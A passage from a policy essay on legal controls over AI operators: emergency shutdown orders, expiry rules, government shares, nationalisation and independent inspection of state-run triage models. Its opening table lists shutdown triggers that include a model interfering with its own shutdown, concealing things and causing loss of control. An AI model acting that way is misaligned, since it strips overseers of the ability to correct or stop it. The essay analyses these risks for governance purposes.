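| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct; interference with a shutdown; concealment by the model; loss of control |
| Action | Licence for all foreign users | Proportionate steps, from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
| Reasons | None beyond the legal grounds | A report to Congress, with no duty to publish it |
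| Challenge | Lawsuit | Petition within 48 hours and an answer within five days; appeal to the D.C. Circuit |
| Expiry | "Until further notice" | None |

The bill would probably not have allowed the June order, because people had manipulated Fable and none of the listed incidents had occurred. But it would leave export controls unchanged, so the Commerce Department could use them again.

Some of the bill's limits are loose. Its definition of "loss of control" includes a model pursuing any goal its developer didn't intend, which could describe an ordinary malfunction. An order stays in force while a company's petition is pending, and the petition fails if the department doesn't answer in time. The bill does tell the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules. The bill would protect the hospitals better if officials also had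 to check, before each order, whether anyone had a working substitute.

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can renew it. In May 2025 the US Energy Department used emergency powers to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its planned closure. The order lasted 90 days, but the department renewed it repeatedly. A stronger rule would end an order after fourteen days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend the Fable order in court by 26 June. Courts can act nearly that fast. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued.

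### Government shares and nationalisation

The Trump administration has also acquired shares in companies. In August 2025 it converted grants to the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10%, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In June 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants. Officials reportedly used it that September to stop the company from idling a mill in Illinois.

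A government could use a golden share in an AI operator to stop it from withdrawing a service that hospitals need. An ordinary stake gives the government less control and, like a loan guarantee, a reason to be lenient with the company. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $500 billion, and suspending a dangerous model would cut the share price by a fifth, the suspension would reduce the value of the government's stake by $10 billion. If the stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed carried no votes, it would give the government this reason to be lenient without giving the public any more control.

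Full nationalisation has had fewer advocates. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people, but it wanted to fund private companies through long contracts rather than take them over. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would be hard to hide and could provoke China to sabotage it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic came closer to compulsion than the commission's proposal did.

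Cost is a serious obstacle to public ownership. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion when it listed, roughly twice annual US defence spending. The government would also need to keep the staff, who could leave for a rival, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. A specialised triage supplier would cost far less to buy, and a health ministry that bought one could keep the service running and open its records to inspectors.

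### Who oversees a state that becomes the operator

But the health ministry might not open those records. The state owned the Post Office throughout the Horizon scandal, and for years this did not help the subpostmasters. A ministry that ran the triage model would have its own reasons to hide a fault, such as an election or claims from injured patients. It could also use the model in ways a private supplier couldn't, for example by searching patients' records for people the police want to find.

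The inspector of a state-run service should not answer to the ministry that runs it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a separate regulator. A state-run triage service would need an inspector whom the health minister can't dismiss, and patients should be able to sue the ministry as they could a company.

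Courts can also stop a government from taking control without legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. He returned them the same day. Judges could act because Truman had announced the seizure and the companies were willing to sue. An AI operator that hopes for government contracts may prefer to settle quietly, so customers and employees should have the right to sue too.

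Legislative consent is a weaker check when the governing party controls the legislature, or when members have only hours to decide. Parliament passed the British Steel law in a day and set no date for it to expire, although ministers promised regular reports. A law for AI services could let ministers step in at once for 30 days and require a vote for anything longer. The ministry would need to start looking for another operator on the first day, because if the vote failed it would have to hand the triage system back or sell it.
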